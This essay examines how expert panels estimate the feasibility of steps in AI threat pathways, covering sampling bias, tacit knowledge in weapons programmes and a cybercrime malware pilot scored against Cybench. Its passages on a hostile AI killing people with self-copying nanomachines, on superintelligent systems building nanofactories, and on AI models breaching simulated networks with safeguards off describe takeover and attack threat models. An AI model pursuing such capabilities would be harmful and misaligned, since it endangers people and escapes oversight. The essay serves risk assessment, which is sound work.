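A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 people take up glass-blowing. Twenty have a knack for it and succeed on 80% of their attempts, and the other eighty succeed on 10%. The average success rate is

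0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

Everyone with the knack carries on, but only ten of the others do. The average success rate among the thirty who remain is

(20 × 80% + 10 × 10%) / 30 = 57%.

An organiser who surveys working glass-blowers about their own attempts will get 57%, even if they all answer truthfully. That figure is right for working glass-blowers but more than double the right figure for beginners, and many AI threat scenarios are about beginners.

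There is little direct evidence of this bias on AI risk panels. Virologists overestimated novices' success in the trial that Parry and colleagues studied, and by more than the other groups did. That is consistent with the bias, but the groups were small and there are other possible explanations. Asking only people who gave up wouldn't solve the problem, because they may exaggerate the difficulty to explain why they stopped.

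### Believers and worriers

People also choose their line of work partly because they think it can succeed. A chemist who considered molecular machines hopeless would probably have spent a career on something else. People who work on preventing a threat are likewise unlikely to have picked one they considered impossible. Both groups should therefore lean towards calling a step feasible, even though one wants it to work and the other wants to prevent it.

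It is hard to tell how much experts' interest in their own field biases their answers. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 people to rank research priorities in AI reliability and security, but it was anonymous, so its organisers couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own areas. Saeri and colleagues let participants rate only the risks they knew about, and acknowledge that this may have selected the people most concerned about each one. This kind of selection is hard to avoid, because most people who know a risk well chose to study it.

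Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteered may be more worried than other experts. They sent 826 traceable invitations and received 163 completed surveys from them, so about 109 of the 272 participants probably came through the open form and professional networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the call and ignored it. The organisers of the 2022 tournament recruited partly through a forum for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks, and they expect their biorisk experts were more concerned than typical attendees of a health security conference.

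The best evidence on how worry affects estimates comes from a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). On a question about human extinction, those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. One table shows a larger gap for an extremely bad outcome, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving it more than a 10% chance. Those figures look wrong, because another table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome, which means that at most half of each group can have gone above 10%. Thinking about the subject may have made people more worried, or worry may have made them think about it.

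If 9% and 5% are about right, a panel made up entirely of people who had thought a lot would give an estimate a little under twice that of a panel of people who hadn't. The bias is real but much smaller than the disagreements among Carlsmith's reviewers.

### What is known about people who don't answer

The error from non-response depends on two things:

error = (1 − r) × (A − N),

where r is the share of people who answer, A is their average answer, and N is the average answer the others would have given. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts that Murray and colleagues approached for their risk models agreed to take part, so r is 0.21. If those nine put a step at 40% on average and the other 34 would have put it at 30%, the panel's figure is about eight points too high. If the others would have said 40% too, the low response rate does no harm at all. The trouble is that N is exactly what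 nobody knows.

Surveys of AI researchers have tried to learn about N by comparing people who answered with people who didn't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate among working email addresses. It cites a biosecurity survey of life scientists with a response rate of 15.7%. The survey team looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

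Earlier surveys found some of the same patterns. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, respondents were again more often academics and had weaker citation records than those who didn't respond. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) reports a much smaller Delphi study in which 15 of 32 invited experts took part. The participants who had published on the topic had a median of 1,195 citations, compared with 2,088 for the 17 experts who didn't respond.

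The busiest and most prominent people tend to be missing from the sample, and so do people in industry, who may know best what current AI systems can do. This doesn't seem to have changed the results of the large survey much. Citation counts had no significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI, and respondents in industry and academia gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%. But the people in industry who answered may differ from those who didn't. More generally, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) rules out a large bias only from the characteristics its researchers measured.

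One older survey tried to find out what its non-respondents thought. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a conference speaker who refused to take part, saying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The researchers worried that other sceptics had also stayed away, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average of their group. The researchers found no support for their worry but stressed that the sample was small. Any of the 28 who shared the speaker's view were probably among the 25 who still hadn't answered.

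Nonresponse could bias a survey of bench scientists more than a survey of AI researchers about their own field. A virologist who ignores a survey about AI and bioterrorism may be avoiding a subject that could embarrass their employer.

### People who aren't free to speak

Employers, funders and secrecy rules limit what experts can say. The malware pilot included staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US cybersecurity agency, and the paper states that participants' views are their own and not their organisations'. People with security clearances may know of relevant work that they can't mention. A panel without them would underestimate how feasible a step is if it has proved easy in secret projects, and overestimate it if those projects have failed. Money can also bias answers in either direction, because a scientist may depend financially on a field looking promising or looking harmless.

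Anonymity helps some people speak. For *Anonymous answers*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts about AI and published their views without names. The experts disagreed with one another, perhaps a sign that they felt free to. But anonymity stops readers from checking who was asked. Righetti takes a middle course, thanking more than thirty people by name for discussions and interviews without attributing particular views to them.

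### Friends of friends

Many organisers find experts by asking other experts for names, a method called snowball sampling. In a small field, it may be the only practical way to find people who don't publish. But people tend to recommend colleagues they respect, and to respect colleagues who agree with them, so the estimate will lean towards the views of whoever the organisers contacted first. The answers will also be too similar to each other, so the panel will look more certain than the field is.

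Choosing experts by reputation doesn't correct for this. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did.

The same people can also turn up in study after study. Murray and colleagues chose experts for their cyber risk models partly because those experts had taken part in similar studies. Experienced participants already understand the procedure, which saves time, but they also carry one panel's selection bias into the next. Agreement between two panels is weaker evidence than it looks if they share members or their members know the same people.

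### Remedies and their limits

The most thorough remedy is to start from a sampling frame, a list of everyone whose judgment is wanted. The large survey of AI researchers built its frame from the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading venues in 2022. Its invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions about risk wouldn't affect whether they took part. An invitation to a threat-pathway panel can't be that vague, because the members have to know what they are preparing for.

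A list of authors also leaves out people who don't publish. When the World Health Organization needed estimates of how much disease comes from food, Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, decided against selecting experts by publications alone. That would have excluded public-health field workers and food-safety professionals in developing countries, who were some of the people closest to the problem.

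Where a list does exist, organisers can draw names from it at random. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trial for a rare bone disease in children whose organisers chose experts this way. Random selection removes the influence of the organisers' preferences, but the people selected can still say no.

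Peer nomination works better with checks. Hald and colleagues began with members of several international networks and kept asking for more names until they had enough people for their panels, 72 in the end. They selected from the nominees using written criteria for background, years of experience and region. Every expert had to declare their interests, and nobody from the task force running the study could be on a panel. (The malware pilot had no such rule, and one of its named participants is also an author of the paper.) *A Latin American, Portuguese and Spanish consensus on a core communication curriculum*, a medical teaching project, had 104 nominees rate each other and favoured those endorsed by people from several institutions or countries. That makes it harder for one circle of friends to fill the panel, though it still rewards reputation.

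Since reputation and credentials predict so little, Hemming and Burgman, in *Who to Trust?*, advise organisers to recruit a diverse group instead of looking for the best expert. For a divisive subject like AI risk, this could mean deliberately inviting people who disagree. Such a panel is good at showing the range of opinion and the reasons behind it, but its average depends partly on whom the organiser chose to invite. If sceptics put a step at 1% and worried experts at 20%, a panel with equal numbers of each has an average of 10.5%. If four-fifths of the field are sceptics, the field's average is 4.8%.

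Payment brings in people who have no particular interest in the subject. Before their main survey, the team surveying AI researchers offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone. A panel takes much more time than the 16 minutes that survey typically took, and Lorenz and Fritz note that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The malware pilot paid $200 for a two-hour workshop, and only to those who could accept it. At that rate, the payment is more of a thank-you than a wage, and it will appeal most to people who are early in their careers or who wanted to come anyway.

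The easiest remedy is to report who refused. Jiang and colleagues recommend recording why people decline, so that organisers can judge whether the reasons are related to the answers those people would have given. Losing someone who thinks the scenario is science fiction biases the results in a way that losing someone who is on holiday does not. The 2020 Delphi study published a table of responses by employer. Both of the government experts it invited took part, as did four of eight from industry, five of twelve academics and four of ten from nonprofits.

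Organisers can also report what work their experts have done. Jiang and colleagues describe a clinical trial whose organisers asked each doctor how many patients they had treated for the disease, and how many with each of the therapies under comparison. Readers learn more about a panellist from such a count than from a job title, and could use it to see how much of an estimate comes from people who have done the work.

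## What interviews with people who attempted the work have found

An organiser who has found the right people can ask them for a probability, or ask what happened when they tried. A baker's estimate that 30% of their loaves fail is useful for a model, but it doesn't show whether the flour was bad, whether the baker needed a teacher, or whether the last twenty loaves all came out fine. Interviewing the baker can reveal this, along with things that nobody wrote down because they seemed too obvious or the attempt failed.

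The written record can leave out much of the work behind an experiment. In Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a published discussion of a book on biological weapons, one reviewer mentions a controversial flu study that took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, and was reported in an eight-page article in *Science*. The book's author, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, adds that important details of the experiment came out only when flu researchers met at the World Health Organization. US government advisers had missed these details in their first review, and learning them led the advisers to reverse their decision to stop publication. She recommends that committees reviewing new technologies include people who use the technology and social scientists who study how research gets done.

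### Copying from instructions

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines what happened when people tried to copy the atomic bomb, which is one test of how much the written record omits. It draws on the history of the bomb's spread and on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, two US weapons laboratories.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* briefly tells the history of the bomb's development. Some physicists expected the design work to be easy, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos for that reason. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among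 the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that much of the skill of designing the weapons exists only in people, so it could be lost if designers retired without training successors. Anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would then have to partly reinvent them.

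The delays are an imperfect measure of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, a massive effort in a Soviet Union devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might make a crude device reasonably quickly.

The interviews show how designers worked once they had powerful computers, which the history can't. The designers were emphatic that their programs, some up to a million lines long, didn't remove the need for human judgement. They may well have been right, but the Cold War had ended, a ban on nuclear tests looked likely, and the few dozen fully experienced designers in the US had good reason to argue that nobody could replace them.

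Ben Ouagrham-Gormley came to a similar view of biological weapons. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she interviewed former US and Soviet weapons scientists, searched archives and spent two years doing fieldwork in Kazakhstan. She compared those two state programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that the work was slow and expensive and rarely achieved what its backers had paid for. Both large programmes had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, because written instructions didn't include all the necessary knowledge. Her 2012 article of the same name concludes that a programme can gather the information and expertise it needs and still fail.

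### Difficulty or bad management

Much of her explanation concerns organisation. She identifies three influences inside a programme (how it divides the work, how managers behave, and the social setting) and five outside it, including money, political priority and foreign help. Soviet staff sometimes falsified results. The US programme had poor coordination and a low priority. The director of South Africa's programme was completely free from political and military control, and used that freedom to enrich himself.

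This makes it harder to judge from the history how difficult a step is. If a programme failed because its managers were corrupt or frightened, its failure is weaker evidence that the science was hard. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery makes this point in Eden and colleagues' roundtable. He says the Soviet programme had so many problems that he wonders how it produced anything useful, so he doesn't think its disappointing results are a good test of what newer genetic methods could do.

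Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, suggests that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation may have helped by giving its scientists some protection from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this because the security services and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. She credits the programme's achievements to its inherited knowledge and to a few directors and politicians who overcame the obstacles. She may be right, but five programmes are too few to show how much each of the eight factors mattered. Montgomery asked for a table comparing the programmes on every factor, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that it might oversimplify how the factors interact.

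Hymans also complains that the book doesn't say clearly what counts as success. She replies that a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can produce mass casualties when delivered. By that standard the US and Soviet programmes both succeeded, even though their armed forces were dissatisfied. Someone who says a programme failed may therefore mean that it produced nothing or that it produced something its customers didn't want, and an interviewer needs to find out which.

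Her most direct challenge to step-by-step estimates is a warning that looking at individual stages of development gives a distorted picture of a programme's chances. Organisation is a shared cause that affects every stage. Suppose half of all amateur film crews are well run and half are badly run, and that each film needs a script, a shoot and an edit. A well-run crew has an 80% chance of completing each stage, and a badly run crew has a 20% chance. The average for each stage is 50%, and three stages at 50% multiply to 12.5%. But the share of crews that finish a film is

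(0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 26%.

Most crews that reach the edit are well run, so the right estimate for the edit, given a finished script and shoot, is about 76%. An expert who has only worked with good crews might say 80% for every stage, which gives 51% for all three, about twice the true figure. A bench scientist who pictures their own laboratory when judging what a secretive group could do might make the same mistake. Describing the group in the question, including how well it is run, helps prevent this.

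Bad organisation can also affect the people who assess threats. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012) examines how US analysts assessed biological threats. The book draws on interviews in the intelligence community, according to Georgia Tech's talk announcement, *Kathleen M. Vogel, "Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?"*. Its cases include Soviet weapons development, two experiments in synthetic genomics, and the mobile weapons laboratories that the US wrongly believed Iraq had. Vogel concludes that social factors in laboratories, organisations and politics shaped the assessments. According to the Carnegie Corporation, which funded the research, she recommends combining technical data with social and political analysis.

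### The dispute over tacit knowledge

These historians take some comfort from their findings. If weapons work depends on skills that people can only pass on in person, a publication or a new machine isn't enough to let someone make a weapon. Hymans goes further and calls the idea of a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think this comfort is mostly misplaced. They and four co-authors published the article in October 2026 for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Their complaint is that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that have little in common. They cite a division into three kinds:

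- Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle.
- Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group whose members work together.

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement, such as working out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed, takes years to acquire and is a barrier for novices. But they argue that people can learn routine laboratory skills much faster, and that treating all these skills as a single barrier overstates the difficulty. They also argue that a person may not need the rarest skills to do harm.

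They draw on their own experience and on the number of people who learn such skills. US institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Some amateurs, including teenagers, do experiments at home.

The degrees are weaker evidence than they seem, because biology students spend years in an equipped laboratory with teachers to copy and ask for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says tacit knowledge spreads through this kind of personal contact. So the figure shows that many people can learn with good teaching, which neither side disputes. The amateurs are better evidence about people working alone, but nobody counts the ones who gave up. Experienced scientists may also have forgotten what they found hard as beginners, so 60 years in laboratories could make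 it harder to judge a novice's chances.

The historical evidence has the opposite weakness, because it covers whole programmes, most of them with ambitious military aims, and is little help in estimating how long a beginner needs to learn any particular skill. A state can fail to build a reliable weapon for its army even if each of its technicians is competent. The two sides could therefore both be right about what they have studied. They disagree about which skills a given harm would require, and the term "tacit knowledge" is too broad to settle that. A laboratory trial with novices, covered in a later section, tests part of this disagreement more directly than history or personal experience.

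Both sides can use Aum Shinrikyo as evidence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the cult's biological programme as a failure. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison in Tokyo. Their study for the Center for a New American Security, *Aum Shinrikyo*, covered both the biological programme and the chemical work behind the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people.

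The study's lead author, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, agreed that practical skill mattered. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that at the launch he spoke of the need for "a hands-on feel" in laboratory biology. But the study, as quoted by Fox News, concluded that the cult's persistence was the key to its success: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error."

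Persistence can partly make up for lack of skill. Someone with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts. The true chance could be higher if they learn from their failures, or lower if they keep making the same mistake. A group that keeps trying also gives the authorities more chances to notice it, and Danzig and colleagues point out that the cult's trial and error led to disruption. Even if an expert is right that a novice would probably fail on the first attempt, the novice may still succeed within a year.

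Governments may neglect other defences if they overrate the barrier, but they may encourage people to try if they publicly understate it. The roundtable quotes al-Qaeda's deputy leader as saying the group considered biological weapons because its enemies "drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

### Memory, motive and newer tools

The historical interviews also depend on old memories. The US ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, so veterans who spoke to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley were often describing work from several decades earlier. People tend to remember a dramatic failure better than a month of routine work, and the veterans knew how the programme had turned out. Their accounts are also hard to check. According to an Arms Control Association review of her book, much of what is now known about the US and Soviet programmes emerged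 after 1991. Comparing the interviews with archives, as she did, helps, but in a programme where staff falsified results, the documents may be no more reliable than the memories.

Interviewees may also distort their accounts for different reasons. A veteran may exaggerate how much skill the work took, or blame a manager for their own mistake. A prisoner may want to look repentant, or less important than they were. These biases may not cancel out, so it is safer to ask several people about the same event, especially former rivals.

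Biology has also changed since these programmes ended. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, points to the gene-editing method CRISPR and asks whether the book's claims will still hold. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in the book that success with new techniques still depends on teams that build up specific skills over a long time. That may be true, but interviews about the 1970s can't establish it. They are more useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong than for estimating a current probability.

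### Building diamond one atom at a time

The same questions come up outside biology. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a hostile AI could kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", self-copying microscopic machines made of a diamond-like material. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the computational physicist titotal investigated whether anyone had tried to build such machines. titotal found no scientific use of the phrase, but did find a research programme behind it called diamondoid mechanosynthesis, the attempt to build structures by pressing molecules together at chosen points.

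The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the main effort, the Nanofactory Collaboration, from the early 2000s. They hoped to complete three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational. In one simulation, the better of two proposed tools for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five. It succeeded every time in a later, more advanced simulation, and only an experiment could show which result was right.

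Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. titotal emailed Moriarty to ask what had happened, and reports consulting no one else from the project. The team had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. Good diamond surfaces took a lot of work to prepare, and when the microscope's tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. They switched to silicon, which was much easier, and had more success.

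The published record contains years of calculations about tools for placing atoms on diamond, but it came out only in an email that the experimenters had got stuck trying to see the surface at all. titotal thinks a theorist could easily miss such a problem, and that nobody outside the field could have predicted it.

Ten months' work by one team is still thin evidence, and Moriarty wasn't neutral. He had criticised the proposals in a long correspondence with a supporter, published on the blog Soft Machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that he also told an interviewer it was a flawed idea to make large objects atom by atom from any material. But he did attempt the work, and his success with silicon suggests that he wasn't looking for an excuse to fail.

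titotal concluded that this line of research was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current pace, if they were possible at all. The first part now looks wrong. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon and extended some of them into chains of four. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. The work comes from a company, CBN Nano Technologies, and companies don't always publish while they are still getting something to work. titotal had found hardly any papers after 2013, but a lack of papers doesn't show that everyone has stopped.

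The experiment also measured how often each step succeeded once the earlier ones had worked, which is rare in this subject. To build a pattern of eight carbon atoms, the team needed four transfers in a row, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, or about 70% for the whole sequence. Even at 97% per step, a hundred steps in a row would all succeed only about 5% of the time, and a useful machine would need far more than a hundred. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an enthusiastic account in a cryonics newsletter, also says that such yields are too low for large structures unless the builders can detect and correct mistakes. The team also worked on silicon, at four degrees above absolute zero, so nobody has yet done what the Nottingham team set out to do on diamond.

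Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, objected to titotal that the human record was the wrong test, because a takeover scenario depends on whether a million superintelligent AI systems could do the work in a few years. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. titotal replied that experiments would probably be the bottleneck, because people in a laboratory work at human speed and an automated laboratory would take years to build. Kokotajlo thought that AI systems with the resources of a cooperative country could build one in a year or two.

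Past human attempts can't tell us what superintelligent systems could do, but they help show which parts of the work take time. Some of Moriarty's ten months went on problems that a better idea might have solved in an afternoon. The rest went on preparing surfaces and carrying a damaged tip back and forth, and an AI system would need faster equipment as well as better ideas to shorten that work.

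## Writing a question that a practitioner can answer

Philip Moriarty could say what went wrong in his team's diamond experiments because they had tried one specific task, with one microscope, for ten months. A panellist judging a step in a threat pathway has no such details unless the question specifies them. "Is it feasible to build diamond atom by atom?" could refer to Moriarty's team working for a year, or to a million superintelligent AI systems working for a decade.

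"Is this feasible?" doesn't specify who is trying, what they have to work with, how long they have, or what counts as success. It also doesn't call for a probability, so one scientist might call a step feasible if it has a 5% chance of working, while another might use the word only for steps that usually work.

### Who, with what, for how long

According to Murray and colleagues, the experts in SaferAI's malware pilot noticed gaps of this kind. They asked how well defended the target was, how good the average criminal group was at using LLMs, and how long the group had. They also wondered whether an LLM that "can solve" a task does so once or consistently, and how many tries it gets. Some experts were already answering on different assumptions.

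SaferAI's later methodology fills several of these gaps. Murray and colleagues rate each attacker's ability on an existing five-level scale and specify the target and the type of attack. They count an LLM as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and they ask the expert to assume that the model can also solve easier tasks but mostly fails at harder ones.

The question is about the average success rate over many attempts, so an expert's range should express uncertainty about that average. A driving instructor may be almost certain that between 45% and 55% of learners pass, even though each learner either passes or fails. Someone who gives a range of 0% to 100% because any single attempt could go either way is describing uncertainty about one attempt instead of the average.

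The question also needs to define success. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as the world population falling below 5,000. Its question about laboratory leaks was harder to settle, because people may never agree on where an outbreak came from. The organisers planned to ask a panel how likely it was that each outbreak had started in a laboratory, and to count a 30% answer as 0.3 of a leak.

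Careful definitions don't always prevent confusion. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous and got widely varying answers. On a question about the average number of starfish per two-minute survey, one participant wrote 60 and later corrected it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. For another question, about stranded turtles, no true figure ever became available because the data collection and reporting methods changed during the study.

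### Assuming the earlier steps have happened

A question about one step also has to specify what has already happened. Experts in the malware pilot were told that the criminals had already used deceptive emails successfully.

Conditional wording suits what practitioners know, because a bench scientist's experience is often limited to projects that got as far as the laboratory. Similarly, in a country where learners must pass a theory test before the practical one, a driving examiner sees only people who have passed the theory. If half of them pass the practical, the examiner can report a pass rate of 50%, but that isn't the share of all learners who would pass.

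Murray and colleagues added a further condition, that the criminals had access to the LLM and could use it however they liked. Access is a separate question because AI companies try to stop criminals from using their models for attacks, and a malware specialist may not know how well that works. Suppose that an attacker succeeds 50% of the time with the LLM and 25% without it, and that 40% of attackers get access. The overall success rate is

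0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%.

Anyone who quotes the 50% as the real-world risk has left out the attackers who couldn't get access.

### Four answers instead of one

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, describe a four-part question as one of the protocol's main components. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, the expert gives:

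1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

The question asks people to consider the extremes first because those who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they set the limits. It also lets them choose their own confidence, which helps because, according to research cited by Hemming and colleagues, people were less overconfident when they had to state it themselves. Perhaps this is because someone can have a good sense of what is plausible without knowing how wide a 90% range should be.

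That should suit bench scientists, because Hemming and colleagues treat putting knowledge into numbers as a separate skill from knowing a subject or adapting that knowledge to a new situation.

The format still doesn't define "best guess", which could mean the most likely value, the middle value or the average. A plumber might say that a repair takes an hour because most repairs do, although a few take all day and the average is two hours. SaferAI's models use the best guess as the most likely value, which would be a mistake if the expert meant the average. The format also has no question about how much of the remaining doubt lies above the range and how much below it. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that the format wasn't designed to produce a full probability distribution on its own.

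The IDEA protocol usually leaves out the fourth question for a single event that either happens or doesn't. Being 80% sure that the probability of one event lies between 20% and 50% has no clear meaning. SaferAI asks all four questions even about probabilities, which makes sense as long as the probability is a success rate over many attempts that someone could in principle count.

### Putting the ranges on the same scale

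If one expert gives a range with 60% confidence and another with 95%, their ranges aren't directly comparable. The usual fix is to stretch or shrink each range to a common target. With L for the lowest value, H for the highest and B for the best guess, the formula is

new L = B − (B − L) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

new H = B + (H − B) × (target confidence / stated confidence).

Suppose an expert's best guess is 30, they are 60% confident that the true value is between 20 and 50, and the organiser wants a 90% range. The multiplier is 90/60 = 1.5. The new lowest value is 30 − 10 × 1.5 = 15, and the new highest is 30 + 20 × 1.5 = 60. If the new range includes impossible values, such as a negative number of starfish, the organiser cuts it off at the natural limit.

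The formula is crude. If an expert's belief follows a bell curve, a 60% range has to grow by a factor of about 1.95 to become a 90% range. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a range that contains only about 79% of the expert's belief, so the panel looks more certain than it is. If an expert is 100% confident in the range 20 to 50, the formula narrows it to between 21 and 48, although the expert never said how likely the outer values were.

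Hemming and colleagues, who used a target of 80%, defend the formula as simple and good enough for its main purpose of letting people compare answers before they discuss them. In their experience, fitting a curve instead makes little difference to the discussion. Their participants also saw the adjusted ranges and could change any that didn't match what they believed. The formula is harder to justify if the organiser skips that check. SaferAI fits curves to the experts' answers when it calculates the final risk.

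### The malware pilot

Murray and colleagues' 2025 pilot is the clearest published example of turning a benchmark into a question about a step. It covered the chance of success at only one step, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware against a large company. The organisers supplied a 25% baseline from professional forecasters in another study.

To describe the LLM's ability, the organisers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles from competitions. Cybench lists the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, as a rough measure of difficulty. The organisers picked five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked how likely the group was to succeed if that puzzle was the hardest the LLM could solve.

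The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle. They spent seven and a half minutes reading a description and making a first estimate, five discussing it in one of two groups, and two and a half revising. They gave a single number each time instead of answering the four-part question, so the results show how much they disagreed but not how unsure each of them was. The table gives the averages of their revised answers.

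| Hardest puzzle the LLM can solve (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the LLMs of that time, which included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They put the chance at 40–65% with an LLM that could solve the whole benchmark.

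The two groups agreed about the weakest LLM, but by the last puzzle Group A's estimate was 47 points above the baseline and Group B's was 13 points above. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an LLM that could do hard technical work would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real attacks, which involve many connected problems, and that few people know how to use an LLM well. The groups disagreed about who the attackers are and what the benchmark measures, and Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't settle either question.

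Answers about the third puzzle revealed a flaw in the question. Two of the three people in Group A who stayed to the end gave a lower estimate for it than for the second, although it had taken humans almost three times as long. One explained that the puzzle was more tedious than creative and that the previous LLM might be more useful. But an LLM that can solve the third puzzle and everything easier can't be less useful than one that can solve nothing harder than the second. The two seem to have judged the puzzle itself instead of the level of ability it represented. SaferAI's later instruction to assume that the LLM can also solve all easier tasks deals with this problem.

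Other participants said they felt inclined instead to raise their estimate each time, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Part of the upward slope in the table may therefore come from the order of the questions.

### Where the benchmark stands now

The most advanced hypothetical LLM that the experts considered now exists. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the best models. SaferAI's rules exclude benchmarks on which the best models score close to the maximum, so Cybench wouldn't qualify today.

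The same has happened to other security tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a general shift from fixed puzzles towards realistic environments. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* charts the length of security task that models can complete with 80% reliability. o1 is near the bottom of the chart, far below models from 2026.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) reports on a much harder test, a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models got through it in every completed run without human help, though AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such use.

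The pilot's 40–65% is out of date for current models because the question assumed that the LLM would fail at anything harder than the chosen puzzle, which is no longer true of the best models. By Group A's reasoning, the figure should now be higher. Group B would probably have to raise its estimate too, since its main objection was that puzzles are isolated, and a simulated network is much closer to the connected problems it had in mind. The pilot gives no way to tell how much higher Group B's estimate would be.

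### Starting from someone else's number

Giving the experts a 25% baseline let them concentrate on the difference an LLM makes, but it risked anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Six of the seven published first estimates for the easiest puzzle were between 25% and 35%. For the second puzzle, one expert wrote 25.1%, which looks like the baseline with a tiny amount added. That may have been a fair judgment of a weak LLM, but distinguishing it from anchoring would require a second panel that never saw the baseline.

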